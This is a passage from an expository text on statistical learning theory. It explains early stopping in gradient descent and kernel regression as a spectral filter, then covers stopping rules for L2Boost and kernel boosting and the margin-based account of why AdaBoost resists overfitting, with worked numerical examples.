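Suppose each label is a true value plus noise, $y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Labels of $\pm 1$ fit this form too, with $f^*(x) = 2p - 1$ and a noise variance of $4p(1-p)$, which is at most 1. Take a linear predictor and let the empirical risk be half the average squared error, which keeps a factor of 2 out of the gradient. Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row, $f_t$ the vector of the $m$ predictions after $t$ steps, and $K = XX^\top/m$ the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by $m$. A gradient step changes the weights by $-\frac{\eta}{m}X^\top(f_t - y)$. Multiplying by $X$ turns this into a rule for the predictions,

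$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta K (f_t - y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad y - f_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)(y - f_t).$$

Starting from zero, the residual after $t$ steps is $(I - \eta K)^t y$. The matrix $K$ is symmetric, so it has $m$ perpendicular eigenvectors. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, every step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Gradient descent has therefore fitted the fraction

$$q = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

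of the labels' component in that direction, provided that $\eta$ is at most one over the largest eigenvalue. With $\eta = 1$ and $t = 10$, the fraction is 99.9% for $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 10% for $\lambda = 0.01$. The second component takes 688 steps to reach 99.9%.

An eigenvector assigns a number to each training example, so it describes a pattern in the labels. Patterns with large eigenvalues give similar inputs similar values, while those with small eigenvalues give similar inputs different values. Early stopping acts as a low-pass filter, keeping the smooth patterns and suppressing the jagged ones, which are learned slowly. Ridge regression, which penalises the norm of the weights, also filters by eigenvalue, but the amount of shrinkage varies with the eigenvalue in a slightly different way.

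### Kernels and their function spaces

The same calculation covers nonlinear predictors if a kernel replaces the inner product. A kernel $K(x, x')$ is a symmetric function that measures how similar two inputs are. The matrix $K$ now has entries $K(x_i, x_j)/m$, and the predictors are weighted sums of similarity functions, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x)$. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is the set of all such sums and their limits, with the norm given by $\|f\|_K^2 = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j K(x_i, x_j)$. A function with a small norm can't change much between similar inputs. For the linear kernel $x \cdot x'$, the norm is the length of the weight vector.

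For example, the kernel $\min(x, x')$ on the interval from 0 to 1 produces functions that start at $f(0) = 0$, and their squared norm is the integral of the squared slope. The line $f(x) = x$ has norm 1. A spike of height 1 and width 0.01 has slopes of $\pm 200$, so its squared norm is 400 and its norm is 20. Fitting one isolated noisy label therefore requires a function with a large norm. For inputs spread evenly over the interval, the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of this kernel is about $0.405/(2j-1)^2$, so gradient descent with step size 1 takes two or three steps to fit most of the first component and about 890 to fit most of the tenth.

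### Noise in the slow components

Let $\mu_j$ be the component of the true values $f^*(x_1), \dots, f^*(x_m)$ along the $j$-th eigenvector. Independent noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ along every eigenvector, because a rotation leaves its distribution of variance unchanged. The prediction along eigenvector $j$ is $q_j$ times the sum of signal and noise. The expected squared distance between $f_t$ and $f^*$, averaged over the training inputs, is therefore

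$$\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_j (1-q_j)^2\mu_j^2}_{\text{squared bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\sum_j q_j^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

This quantity is the estimation error. Each step lowers the bias by fitting more of the signal and raises the variance by fitting more of the noise. The error in component $j$ is smallest when the fitted fraction is $q_j = \mu_j^2/(\mu_j^2 + \sigma^2)$, which is 96% if the signal is five times the noise's standard deviation and 20% if it is half the standard deviation. Gradient descent can't set these fractions separately, because a single stopping time determines them all.

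Suppose there are 100 examples with noise variance 1. One direction has eigenvalue 0.5 and a strong signal, $\mu^2 = 100$. Fifty directions have eigenvalue 0.01 and a weak signal, $\mu^2 = 0.25$ each. The remaining 49 have eigenvalue zero and no signal, and gradient descent never fits them. The next table uses $\eta = 1$. Its second column gives the effective number of fitted directions, which is the sum of the fractions $q_j$.

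| steps | fitted directions | squared bias | variance | estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.373 | 0.003 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.117 |
| 22 | 10.9 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 32.7 | 0.017 | 0.211 | 0.228 |
| 1,000 | 51.0 | 0.000 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

Ten steps of gradient descent fit the strong direction almost completely, including its noise, which adds only 0.01 to the variance. Nearly all the later increase in prediction error comes from the fifty weak directions, each of which adds four times as much noise as signal once fitted.

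If each slow direction had a signal of $\mu^2 = 25$ instead, the best stopping time would be step 324, and stopping at step 22 would leave most of the signal unlearned. The eigenvalues depend on the inputs and the kernel but not on the labels, so early stopping helps only if the signal happens to lie mainly in directions with large eigenvalues.

### Boosting with a linear base learner

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, which appeared in a journal in 2003, found the same filter in boosting. Their L2Boost refits the residuals with the same method in every round. They analyse linear methods, in which the fitted values are $Hy$ for a matrix $H$ that depends only on the inputs. A smoothing spline, which fits a smooth curve by penalising its curvature, is of this kind. Counting the initial fit as round 0, the predictions after $k$ rounds are

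$$f_k = \big(I - (I - H)^{k+1}\big)\,y.$$

This is gradient descent with $H$ in place of $\eta K$. If $H$ is symmetric with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 1, the squared bias and variance are

$$\frac1m\sum_j (1-\lambda_j)^{2k+2}\mu_j^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\sum_j \big(1 - (1-\lambda_j)^{k+1}\big)^2.$$

When all the eigenvalues are positive, the bias shrinks exponentially and the variance rises towards $\sigma^2$ in exponentially smaller steps. In ordinary linear regression, each extra parameter adds $\sigma^2/m$ to the variance. Bühlmann and Yu offer this difference as a partial explanation of boosting's resistance to overfitting, since late rounds add terms to the ensemble but hardly any variance. The number of base learners therefore seems to be a poor measure of capacity here.

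The limit of $\sigma^2$ isn't a good result in itself, because using each noisy label as the prediction gives the same error. The formula also applies only at the training inputs, so it doesn't describe how an ensemble that fits every label behaves between them.

Boosting also needs a weak base learner. Bühlmann and Yu prove that the first round of boosting improves on the initial fit if $\mu_j^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $1/(1-\lambda_j)^2 - 1$ in every direction whose eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is below 1. This threshold rises from 0.23 at $\lambda_j = 0.1$ to 99 at $\lambda_j = 0.9$. If all the eigenvalues are 0 or 1, as in least squares on a fixed set of features, boosting changes nothing because the learner can fit nothing more in the residuals.

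One simulation used 100 examples with noise variance 2 and a spline whose eigenvalues add up to 20. This learner was too strong even without boosting, and the error was lowest when its single fit was scaled down to 76%. Many rounds of boosting with each fit scaled down to 2% came close to that error. Boosting the full-strength spline overfit slowly. After 761 rounds the error was 1.088, well below its limit of 2, and was changing by only 0.01% per round.

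For smoothing splines, Bühlmann and Yu prove that L2Boost can reach the best possible rate. If the true function has $\nu$ derivatives and the spline penalises the $r$-th derivative, with $r \le \nu$, the right stopping time is of order $m^{2r/(2\nu+1)}$ and the estimation error is of order $m^{-2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$. With $r = 2$ and $m = 10{,}000$ examples, the stopping time is about 1,600 rounds for $\nu = 2$ and 190 for $\nu = 3$, up to constants. Smoother functions need fewer rounds because they have less signal in the slowly learned components. Since $\nu$ is unknown in practice, Bühlmann and Yu choose the stopping time by five-fold cross-validation.

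### Two paths that drift apart

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, extend the analysis to inputs drawn at random and to errors on new inputs. They compare two gradient descent paths that start from zero. The sample path is computed from the $m$ examples, and the population path is computed from the whole distribution, which is unknown in practice. The population path converges to $f^*$, while the sample path usually converges to a function that fits the noise. Bias is the distance from the population path to $f^*$, and variance is the distance between the two paths.

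The bias depends on how much signal lies in the slow directions. Yao and colleagues assume that the component of $f^*$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\lambda^r$ times that of some function of size at most $R$. A larger $r$ means less signal in the slow directions, and $r = \tfrac12$ corresponds to an $f^*$ in the kernel's function space. With steps of size 1, the unfitted part in such a direction after $t$ steps is at most $\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^t R$. This bound is largest when $\lambda$ is near $r/t$, where it is about $(r/(et))^r R$, or about 3.7% of $R$ for $r = 1$ and ten steps.

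The gap between the paths grows because the sample gradient differs from the population gradient. The difference is of order $1/\sqrt m$ times the norm of the current predictor, which is at most $\sqrt t$ times the largest label. Accumulating these differences over $t$ steps contributes another factor of $\sqrt t$, so the gap is at most of order $t/\sqrt m$.

Setting $t/\sqrt m$ equal to $t^{-r}$ gives a stopping time of $m^{1/(2r+2)}$ and a root-mean-square error of order $m^{-r/(2r+2)}$. For $r = \tfrac12$ and 10,000 examples, the stopping time is 22 steps. If the step sizes shrink like $(t+1)^{-\theta}$ with $\theta < 1$, the exponent of the stopping time is divided by $1 - \theta$, so $\theta = \tfrac12$ needs 465 steps. The error rate is the same, but constant steps reach it fastest.

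Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rate is not the best possible, which is $m^{-r/(2r+1)}$ if nothing is known about the eigenvalues. For $r = \tfrac12$, halving the error takes 64 times as much data at their rate and 16 times as much at the best one. The best rate is hard to reach because the sample and population paths have different eigenvectors, so they can't be compared one direction at a time. They cite a 2006 result by Bauer, Pereverzev and Rosasco that reaches the best rate when $r$ is at least $\tfrac12$. The stopping rule also depends on $r$, which is unknown, like Bühlmann and Yu's $\nu$.

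Cheng (2026), in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters*, derives formulas, rather than upper bounds, for the bias and variance on new inputs. They apply to a fixed kernel and a wide range of filters, including gradient descent with infinitely small steps. These formulas could support sharper stopping rules, which Cheng leaves to later work. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes when stopping such a gradient descent run early helps.

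### A stopping time from the eigenvalues

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, give a rule that needs no held-out data and no knowledge of how smooth $f^*$ is within the kernel's function space. Write $s$ for the total step size so far. They show that the fitted fraction $q_j$ always lies between half of $\min(1, s\lambda_j)$ and the whole of it. The effective number of fitted directions is therefore, within a factor of two,

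$$N(s) = \sum_j \min(1, s\lambda_j).$$

The variance is at most of order $\sigma^2 N(s)/m$. If $f^*$ has norm at most 1, the squared bias is at most of order $1/s$, because a function of limited norm can't have a large component where $\lambda$ is small. The rule stops at the last step where

$$\frac{\sigma^2 N(s)}{m} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4e^2 s},$$

that is, just before the noise term overtakes a fixed multiple of the bias term. Raskutti and colleagues state the rule through the local Rademacher complexity $\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_j\min(\lambda_j, 1/s)}$, and squaring their inequality gives this form.

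They prove that, with high probability, the estimation error at each step up to the stopping time is at most $4/(es)$. If $\lambda_j$ shrinks like $j^{-2\nu}$, then $N(s)$ grows like $s^{1/(2\nu)}$, and the error at the stopping time is of order $(\sigma^2/m)^{2\nu/(2\nu+1)}$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. For the kernel $\min(x, x')$, $N(s)$ is about $0.64\sqrt s$ for large $s$, and $\nu$ is 1, so eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter. A kernel with only $r$ nonzero eigenvalues gives an error of order $\sigma^2 r/m$.

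In one simulation by Raskutti and colleagues, the true function is $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, which has norm exactly 1 under this kernel, and there are 100 evenly spaced inputs with noise variance 1. With steps of size 0.25, the error was lowest at or before about 20 steps, and the inequality above stops training after 10. They also compared their rule with holding out half the data and with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which adds a penalty of $2\sigma^2/m$ per fitted direction to the training error. Over 10,000 random draws for each of several sample sizes up to 300, their rule had the lowest error of the three for samples larger than 50, with the noise variance estimated from the data.

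In the example with fifty weak directions, $f^*$ has norm 3.8, which violates the condition on the norm. Without adjustment, the rule stops after one step, where the error is 0.375. If we rescale the kernel so that $f^*$ has norm 1, the rule stops after 8 steps, and the error is 0.119, close to the minimum of 0.110. So the user must know the approximate norm of $f^*$. Raskutti and colleagues also warn that the rule may be fragile if $f^*$ isn't in the chosen function space. Stopping based on held-out data doesn't require $f^*$ to be in that space.

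A simpler rule stops once the training error has fallen to the noise level. *EarlyStopping*, a survey and software package by Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), explains why this should work. Averaged over the noise, the training error is roughly $\sigma^2$ plus the squared bias minus the variance, so it reaches $\sigma^2$ at about the point where the squared bias equals the variance. The error there is at most about twice the lowest possible, since at any other time one of the two terms would be at least as large. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, proves that a rule based on this principle reaches the best rate for several kinds of kernel.

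In the 51-direction example, the expected training error falls to 1 at step 11, where the estimation error is 0.116. But the average square of 100 noise values typically differs from 1 by about 0.14, which is more than the expected training error changes between steps 10 and 22, when it falls from 1.00 to 0.89. Ziebell and colleagues report that this kind of variation limits a related filter that fits one eigenvector at a time. If the best stopping time is of smaller order than $\sqrt m$, no rule that decides as it goes can be optimal. They recommend running a little past the stopping point and then choosing among the earlier iterations with a penalty on the number of fitted directions.

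### Other losses and localised complexity

With the logistic or exponential loss, the gradient is no longer linear in the predictions, so the components don't evolve separately and there is no exact filter. Wei, Yang and Wainwright's *Early Stopping for Kernel Boosting Algorithms* (2019) derives the stopping time without one. It studies kernel boosting, which does not choose base learners greedily, with the losses used in L2Boost, LogitBoost and AdaBoost.

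They measure how well functions can correlate with Gaussian noise, counting only functions $g$ with norm at most 1 and root-mean-square value at most $\delta$ on the training inputs. This localised Gaussian complexity is $G(\delta) = E\sup_g \frac1m\sum_i z_i g(x_i)$, where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The critical radius $\delta_m$ is the smallest $\delta$ for which $G(\delta) \le \delta^2/\sigma$. They prove that after $T$ steps of constant size, the squared error is at most of order $1/T + \delta_m^2$, for $T$ up to a constant multiple of $1/\delta_m^2$. Further steps have no guaranteed benefit, so the stopping time is of order $1/\delta_m^2$.

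Wei and colleagues' stopping rule matches Raskutti and colleagues' rule for the squared loss, up to constants. Wei and colleagues bound $G(\delta)$ by $\sqrt{\frac2m\sum_j \min(\delta^2, \lambda_j)}$, and substituting $s = 1/\delta^2$ turns their condition into $2\sigma^2 N(s)/m \le 1/s$.

Localising also improves the rate. For the kernel $\min(x, x')$, a complexity term for the whole norm ball, like the one in Zhang and Yu's analysis, would give an error of order $m^{-1/2}$. The localised term gives $m^{-2/3}$ because it excludes functions far from $f^*$ on the training inputs.

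The proof also shows that, with high probability, the norm of $f_t - f^*$ stays below a constant until about $1/\delta_m^2$ steps. The general bound on the norm allows growth like $\sqrt t$. For 10,000 examples and this kernel, the stopping time is on the order of 464 steps, at which point $\sqrt t$ is about 22. In a typical run, the gradients are too small and too inconsistent to move the weights that far.

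The theorem's constants are a serious weakness for classification losses. The number of steps it allows is $1/\delta_m^2$ divided by eight times the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss over the region the predictions may visit. With the values that Wei and colleagues give, that divisor is at least about 6,000 for the logistic loss and 71 million for the exponential loss. Even if $\delta_m^2$ were exactly $m^{-2/3}$, the theorem would allow no steps with fewer than about 460,000 examples for the logistic loss or 600 billion for the exponential loss. The theorem also covers only the average of all the predictors up to $T$, although Wei and colleagues strongly suspect that the last predictor performs as well.

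The predicted exponent nevertheless worked well in simulations with samples of ordinary size. For L2Boost and LogitBoost with a similar kernel, Wei and colleagues stopped after $(7m)^\kappa$ steps and tried several exponents. With the theoretical value $\kappa = 2/3$ (79 steps for 100 examples), the error stayed close to that of the best stopping time. The exponents 1/3 and 1 (9 and 700 steps) did substantially worse. The theory supplied the exponent, but they chose the factor 7 by trial.

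### What counts as capacity

In this view, capacity is the effective number of fitted directions, which grows smoothly during training and can't exceed $m$. The kernel $\min(x, x')$ can match any labels on distinct positive inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite, but after a total step size of 100, gradient descent has fitted only about 6 directions. Unlike the VC dimension, this number depends on the inputs as well as the function class.

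Fitting one unit of noise in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds an amount proportional to $1/\lambda$ to the squared norm of the predictor. In the example with fifty weak directions, noise in a weak direction therefore adds 50 times as much as the same amount of noise in the strong direction. The typical norm of the predictor is 2.1 after 22 steps and 8.0 after 1,000, while the norm of $f^*$ is 3.8. Limiting the norm thus also holds back the slow directions, but the number of fitted directions gives the variance more directly.

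### When the base learner is chosen greedily

Ordinary boosting chooses each base learner greedily, so the matrix $H$ changes from round to round and depends on the noisy labels. The formula $I - (I-H)^{k+1}$ therefore no longer holds. The noise is also no longer spread evenly over the directions that boosting fits, because boosting chose those directions partly to fit the noise.

Ziebell and colleagues analyze orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of squared-loss boosting that adds one feature per round and refits all the weights. The estimation error still splits into a falling part, the signal outside the chosen features, and a rising part, the noise within them. But both parts are random here, and each round adds noise of order $\sigma^2 \ln p/m$, where $p$ is the number of features to choose from, compared with $\sigma^2/m$ for a feature fixed in advance.

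Choosing which feature to fit also helps a lot when few features matter. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, noise variance 1 and 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal size, and $f^*$ is just one of the features. All 1,000 directions have the same eigenvalue, so gradient descent fits the same fraction of each, and its estimation error at the best stopping time is 0.091. A greedy algorithm picks the right feature in the first round, which brings its error down to about 0.0001. A second round adds the feature that happens to match the noise best, which raises the error by about 0.0012, twelve times as much as adding a feature fixed in advance would.

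Bühlmann and Yu's results are consistent with this. They simulated 200 examples with 100 predictors and used a version of boosting that chose one predictor in each round and fit a spline to it. With cross-validated stopping, boosting had an error of 11.87, compared with 14.44 for the best additive model built by forward selection. Their formulas don't cover this version, but Bühlmann and Yu believe that boosting has a clear advantage mainly in high-dimensional problems like this one.

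Stopping rules for greedy selection therefore rely on sparsity instead of eigenvalues. Stankewitz (2022), in *Early stopping for L²-boosting in high-dimensional linear models*, stops matching pursuit when the training error reaches an estimate of the noise level. In simulations, this did about as well as criteria that compute the whole path, with a fraction of the computation. If the threshold rises with each round and the noise estimate is accurate enough, the error for a target with $r$ relevant features is of order $\sigma^2 r \ln p/m$, the best possible rate. Bühlmann (2006), in *Boosting for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, proves that the version of squared-loss boosting that leaves earlier weights unchanged is consistent even when the number of features grows almost exponentially with $m$. The proof assumes a bound on the 1-norm of the true weights, the same norm that Zhang and Yu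 use to measure the ensemble.

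## The view that boosting need not be stopped

In many experiments, boosting does not get worse when it runs for a long time, contrary to what the accounts so far suggest. The test error often keeps falling long after the ensemble has fitted every training label, even though the ensemble's 1-norm and number of base learners keep growing.

In a 1998 paper, Schapire and colleagues ran AdaBoost on "letter", a benchmark for recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, with the decision-tree program C4.5 as the base learner. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the training error was still zero, but the test error had fallen to 3.1%, even though the ensemble now contained more than two million tree nodes. Since both ensembles fit the training sample perfectly, a capacity measure based on the number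 of base learners would wrongly favour the smaller one.

The margins did change after round five. With more than two labels, the margin is the correct label's share of the weighted vote minus the largest share for any wrong label. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

### A bound without the number of rounds

Suppose that the base class has VC dimension $d$ and that there are two labels. Schapire and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ensemble $f$ and every threshold $\theta > 0$ satisfy

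$$P\big(y f(x) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with margin} \le \theta \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{d\,\log^2(m/d)}{\theta^2} + \log\frac1\delta\right)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The number of rounds does not appear, and the bound covers any weighted vote, however one found it.

The proof replaces the ensemble with a much smaller one. It is simplest for a finite base class of $|S|$ members.

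1. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Draw $N$ base learners at random with these probabilities and take their plain average.
2. On any given example, the average differs from the scaled ensemble by more than $\theta/2$ in a given direction with probability at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$.
3. There are at most $|S|^N$ such averages, so for all of them at once, the share of training examples with a margin below $\theta/2$ is close to the probability of such a margin on new data.
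4. Moving from the ensemble to the average and back costs $2e^{-N\theta^2/8}$ in total. The threshold drops from $\theta$ on the sample to 0 on new data to leave room for the two moves.

With a million possible trees, 10,000 examples and $\theta = 0.5$, the best $N$ is about 106. The bound treats a vote among 1,000 trees, or a million, as an average of 106. At 99% confidence, it adds about 0.35 to the share of small margins, or about 0.04 with a million examples. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are very loose and become meaningful only with tens of thousands of examples.

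They also prove that AdaBoost raises the margins. If every base learner beats guessing by at least $\gamma$, the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, for any $\theta$ below $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.05$, the share is at most $e^{-0.0103k}$ after $k$ rounds. After 1,000 rounds this bound is about 0.00003, which is less than one example in a sample of 10,000, so none remains.

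Averaging alone does not make a vote simple. Schapire and colleagues construct a base class that contains the two constant predictions and functions that give one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else. A vote among $2m$ of these can fit any sample of $m$ points, but it is tied everywhere else, so it gives no information about new points. Its margins on the sample are all $1/m$, and with a threshold that small the bound rightly gives no useful guarantee.

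### How the margin bound uses the norm

The margin divides the output by the 1-norm, and the same complexity argument that Zhang and Yu use gives a margin bound directly. Take a loss that is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least $\theta$, and a straight line in between. This loss is never below the classification error, and its steepest slope is $1/\theta$. After scaling, every ensemble has 1-norm 1. The bound $2\gamma(\beta)\beta R_m(S)$ on the gap, with $\beta = 1$ and slope $1/\theta$, becomes

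$$P\big(yf(x) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with margin below } \theta \;+\; \frac{2R_m(S)}{\theta},$$

on average over samples and for a $\theta$ fixed in advance.

If the weights are not scaled, their total cancels. For an ensemble with 1-norm $\beta$, a margin of $\theta$ means an output of $\theta\beta$. The loss then falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of $\theta\beta$, so its slope is $1/(\theta\beta)$, while the complexity of the ensembles is $\beta R_m(S)$. The product of the slope and the complexity is $R_m(S)/\theta$ for every $\beta$, so a large weight total is harmless if the outputs grow in proportion. For one-split trees on ten features and 10,000 examples, where $R_m(S)$ is at most about 0.05, margins of at least 0.5 on every training example would limit the error to 0.2, but margins of 0.1 would give no guarantee.

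Zhang and Yu reach a different conclusion because they bound the risk under the training loss, and the exponential loss does depend on scale. Exponential loss and classification error can move in opposite directions. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, ran AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees on 200 noisy examples. The exponential loss on held-out data grew exponentially throughout 1,000 rounds, while the classification error kept falling. A stopping rule based on the held-out loss would have stopped after one round. In a reply to that paper, Freund and Schapire add that if an ensemble classifies the sample perfectly, scaling up its weights brings its exponential loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing any predictions.

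Without early stopping, the outputs of boosting no longer estimate probabilities. In the same simulation, the true probabilities were all 0.1 or 0.9, but after only ten rounds nearly all the estimates were below 0.01 or above 0.99. The need for accurate probabilities is therefore a reason to stop early, which may not apply when only labels are needed.

### The limit on separable data

Suppose that some ensemble classifies every training example correctly, and let $\rho$ be the largest value that the smallest margin on the sample can take. Zhang and Yu prove that if boosting uses the exponential loss and caps its step size at a constant $h < \rho$, the smallest margin ends within $h$ of $\rho$. Their proof reuses the bound on the optimisation shortfall.

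1. Let $A$ be the logarithm of the empirical risk, which is 0 for the zero function. Take an ensemble of 1-norm 1 with margins of at least $\rho$, and multiply it by $B$. This reference has norm $B$ and satisfies $A \le -\rho B$.
2. After $k$ rounds the total step size is at most $kh$. For an exact search, the multi-step bound gives
$$A(f_k) \;\le\; -\rho B\,\frac{kh}{B + kh} + \frac{kh^2}{2}.$$
3. The reference can be as large as one likes. Letting $B$ go to infinity gives $A(f_k) \le -kh(\rho - h/2)$. Zhang and Yu allow each search to miss the best value by up to $h^2/2$, which changes $h/2$ to $h$.
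4. No single example can have a loss above $m$ times the average, so $y_i f_k(x_i) \ge kh(\rho - h) - \ln m$ for every $i$. The 1-norm is at most $kh$. Once the right-hand side is positive, dividing by the norm gives
$$\text{smallest margin} \;\ge\; \rho - h - \frac{\ln m}{kh}.$$

The last term vanishes as training goes on. With $\rho = 0.2$, $h = 0.01$ and 10,000 examples, every margin is at least 0.15 after about 23,000 rounds. The total step size is then 230, far above the order of $\ln m = 9.2$ that Zhang and Yu's consistency theorem allows for this loss. The constant cap does no harm here, even though the sum of its squares diverges, because the errors grow by at most $h^2$ per round while the logarithm of the loss falls by $\rho h$.

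On separable data the weights grow without bound, but when the steps are small, their proportions approach those of an ensemble with the largest possible margin. That ensemble does not necessarily predict well. In the six-point example, the largest possible margin is 1/3, which boosting's three trees reach with equal weights. The resulting ensemble fits the flipped label at 6 and predicts new examples worse than the first tree alone.

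The margin bound does not help in such cases. As with Høgsgaard's bound, a fixed share of noisy labels lowers the margins. If one label in six is noise, at least about a sixth of the training examples must have margins below any fixed $\theta$ once the sample is large. AdaBoost can still fit these examples, but only with margins that shrink as $m$ grows.

### Larger margins without lower error

If margins explain boosting's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. Leo Breiman tested this with arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that maximises the smallest margin, and found that it had a higher test error than AdaBoost. Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans also tried to maximise the smallest margin, using linear programming to reweight AdaBoost's trees. Schapire and colleagues report that in these experiments, such changes raised the error more often than they lowered it. In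 one of Breiman's experiments, the error rose even though every training example's margin increased, but the data set had only 351 examples, too few for the theorem to give a useful bound.

Breiman had also proved a bound that depends only on the smallest margin and is tighter than the 1998 bound, which made the failure of arc-gv harder to dismiss. Defenders of the margin theory have two answers. The first is that the base learners may differ in complexity, which affects the bound along with the margins. Two algorithms that call the same tree program can produce trees of very different sizes. Lev Reyzin and Schapire examined this in a 2006 paper on how boosting the margin can also increase the complexity of the classifier.

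The second answer is that the whole distribution of margins matters, and the smallest margin summarises it poorly. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, credit Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou with a 2013 bound that improves on Breiman's by using more of the distribution. But they note that other algorithms designed to maximise margins have also done worse than AdaBoost in practice.

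Kristin Bennett found a further mismatch between the margin theory and test error when she reran some of Mease and Wyner's simulations. With 10% label noise, larger trees gave larger margins and lower test error, as the theory predicts. Without noise, larger trees still gave larger margins, but one-split trees predicted as well or better. The margin theory explains why boosting for many rounds need not increase test error, but it does not reliably predict which of two ensembles will have the lower test error.

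### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent bounds differ in whether they contain the rounds, the margins or neither.

| bound | number of rounds | margin |
|---|---|---|
| Freund and Schapire, 1997 | bound grows with it | absent |
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | absent | measured on the sample |
| Futami and Nitanda, 2025, for kernel boosting | enters through the total step size | assumed |
| Høgsgaard, 2026, for AdaBoost | absent after $\ln(m)/\gamma^2$ rounds | replaced by an assumed edge $\gamma$ |

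Høgsgaard's bound contains neither quantity but is still close to the margin view. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, assuming an edge of $\gamma$ under every weighting of the sample is equivalent to assuming that some ensemble has a margin of at least $2\gamma$ on every training example.

The newer bound is much smaller when its assumption holds. Leaving out constants, its main term is 0.0017 with $d = 2$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million examples, while the corresponding term in the 1998 bound at $\theta = 0.1$ is 0.19. But the earlier bound also covers samples in which some examples have small or negative margins.

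### Keeping the damage of a noisy label local

Wyner and Mease defend long runs on different grounds. They argue that an ensemble can fit a noisy label and still predict correctly almost everywhere around it. Wyner and colleagues call such a classifier "spiked-smooth", meaning that it is smooth overall with narrow spikes at the noisy points.

They illustrate this with 20 points in a square, placed so that each of 20 rows and 20 columns contains one point. The label is $+$ with probability 0.75 everywhere, and five of the points happen to be $-$. The best rule predicts $+$ throughout. Trees usually split halfway between neighbouring training values, so no ensemble of trees can vary within any of the 400 cells. Several rules fit all 20 points:

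- A rule that predicts $-$ only in the five cells with a $-$ point is wrong on 1.25% of the square.
- A rule that splits on only one feature must predict $-$ in five whole columns, which is 25%.
- A sum of one-split trees can predict $-$ where the five affected rows cross the five affected columns, which is 25 cells or 6.25%.

With $m$ points and $\ell$ features, the most local rule is wrong on a share $(1-p)/m^{\ell-1}$ of the space, where $p$ is the probability of $+$. With two or more features, this share goes to zero as $m$ grows, so a classifier can fit every noisy label and still be consistent. For one-split trees, the share does not shrink with $m$. This suggests that larger trees are safer when the labels are noisy, contrary to the usual advice about base learners.

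The cell argument shows that a harmless interpolating rule exists, but not that AdaBoost finds it. To argue that it does, Wyner and colleagues split a run of 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100 and treat each block as a separate ensemble. Each block fits the whole sample, because AdaBoost can reach zero training error from any starting weights. The full ensemble is therefore a sum of ten interpolating classifiers. The blocks agree on the training labels, and if their errors elsewhere fall in different places, the sum cancels many of them. A random forest similarly averages full-size trees grown on random resamples of the data.

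They divided 100 rounds of AdaBoost into ten blocks of ten and measured the correlation between the blocks' errors in a problem with five features and 400 examples. It averaged 0.49, compared with 0.81 for parts of a random forest and 0.92 for parts of a plain average of trees fitted to resampled data. Over 200 repetitions, the share of new points on which AdaBoost disagreed with the best possible rule fell from 19% after ten rounds to 15% after 100, even though it already fitted the training sample after ten.

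### Long runs in simulations

Wyner and colleagues tested AdaBoost on pure noise. They drew 5,000 examples with 20 features and gave 1,000 of them the label $-$ at random. With trees of depth eight, AdaBoost wrongly predicted $-$ on 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000, while still fitting all 1,000 minority labels. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, would be wrong on about 20%. A stopping rule that reacted to the early rise in error would have ended boosting near its worst point.

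Pure noise is an easy problem, though, because a constant prediction is already the best possible rule. In their reply to Mease and Wyner, who ran the same kind of test in 2008, Bühlmann and Yu object that a stopped model correctly shows there is little to learn. They add that boosting should start from the overall frequency of the labels, and when they started it there, their version of boosting got worse from the first round.

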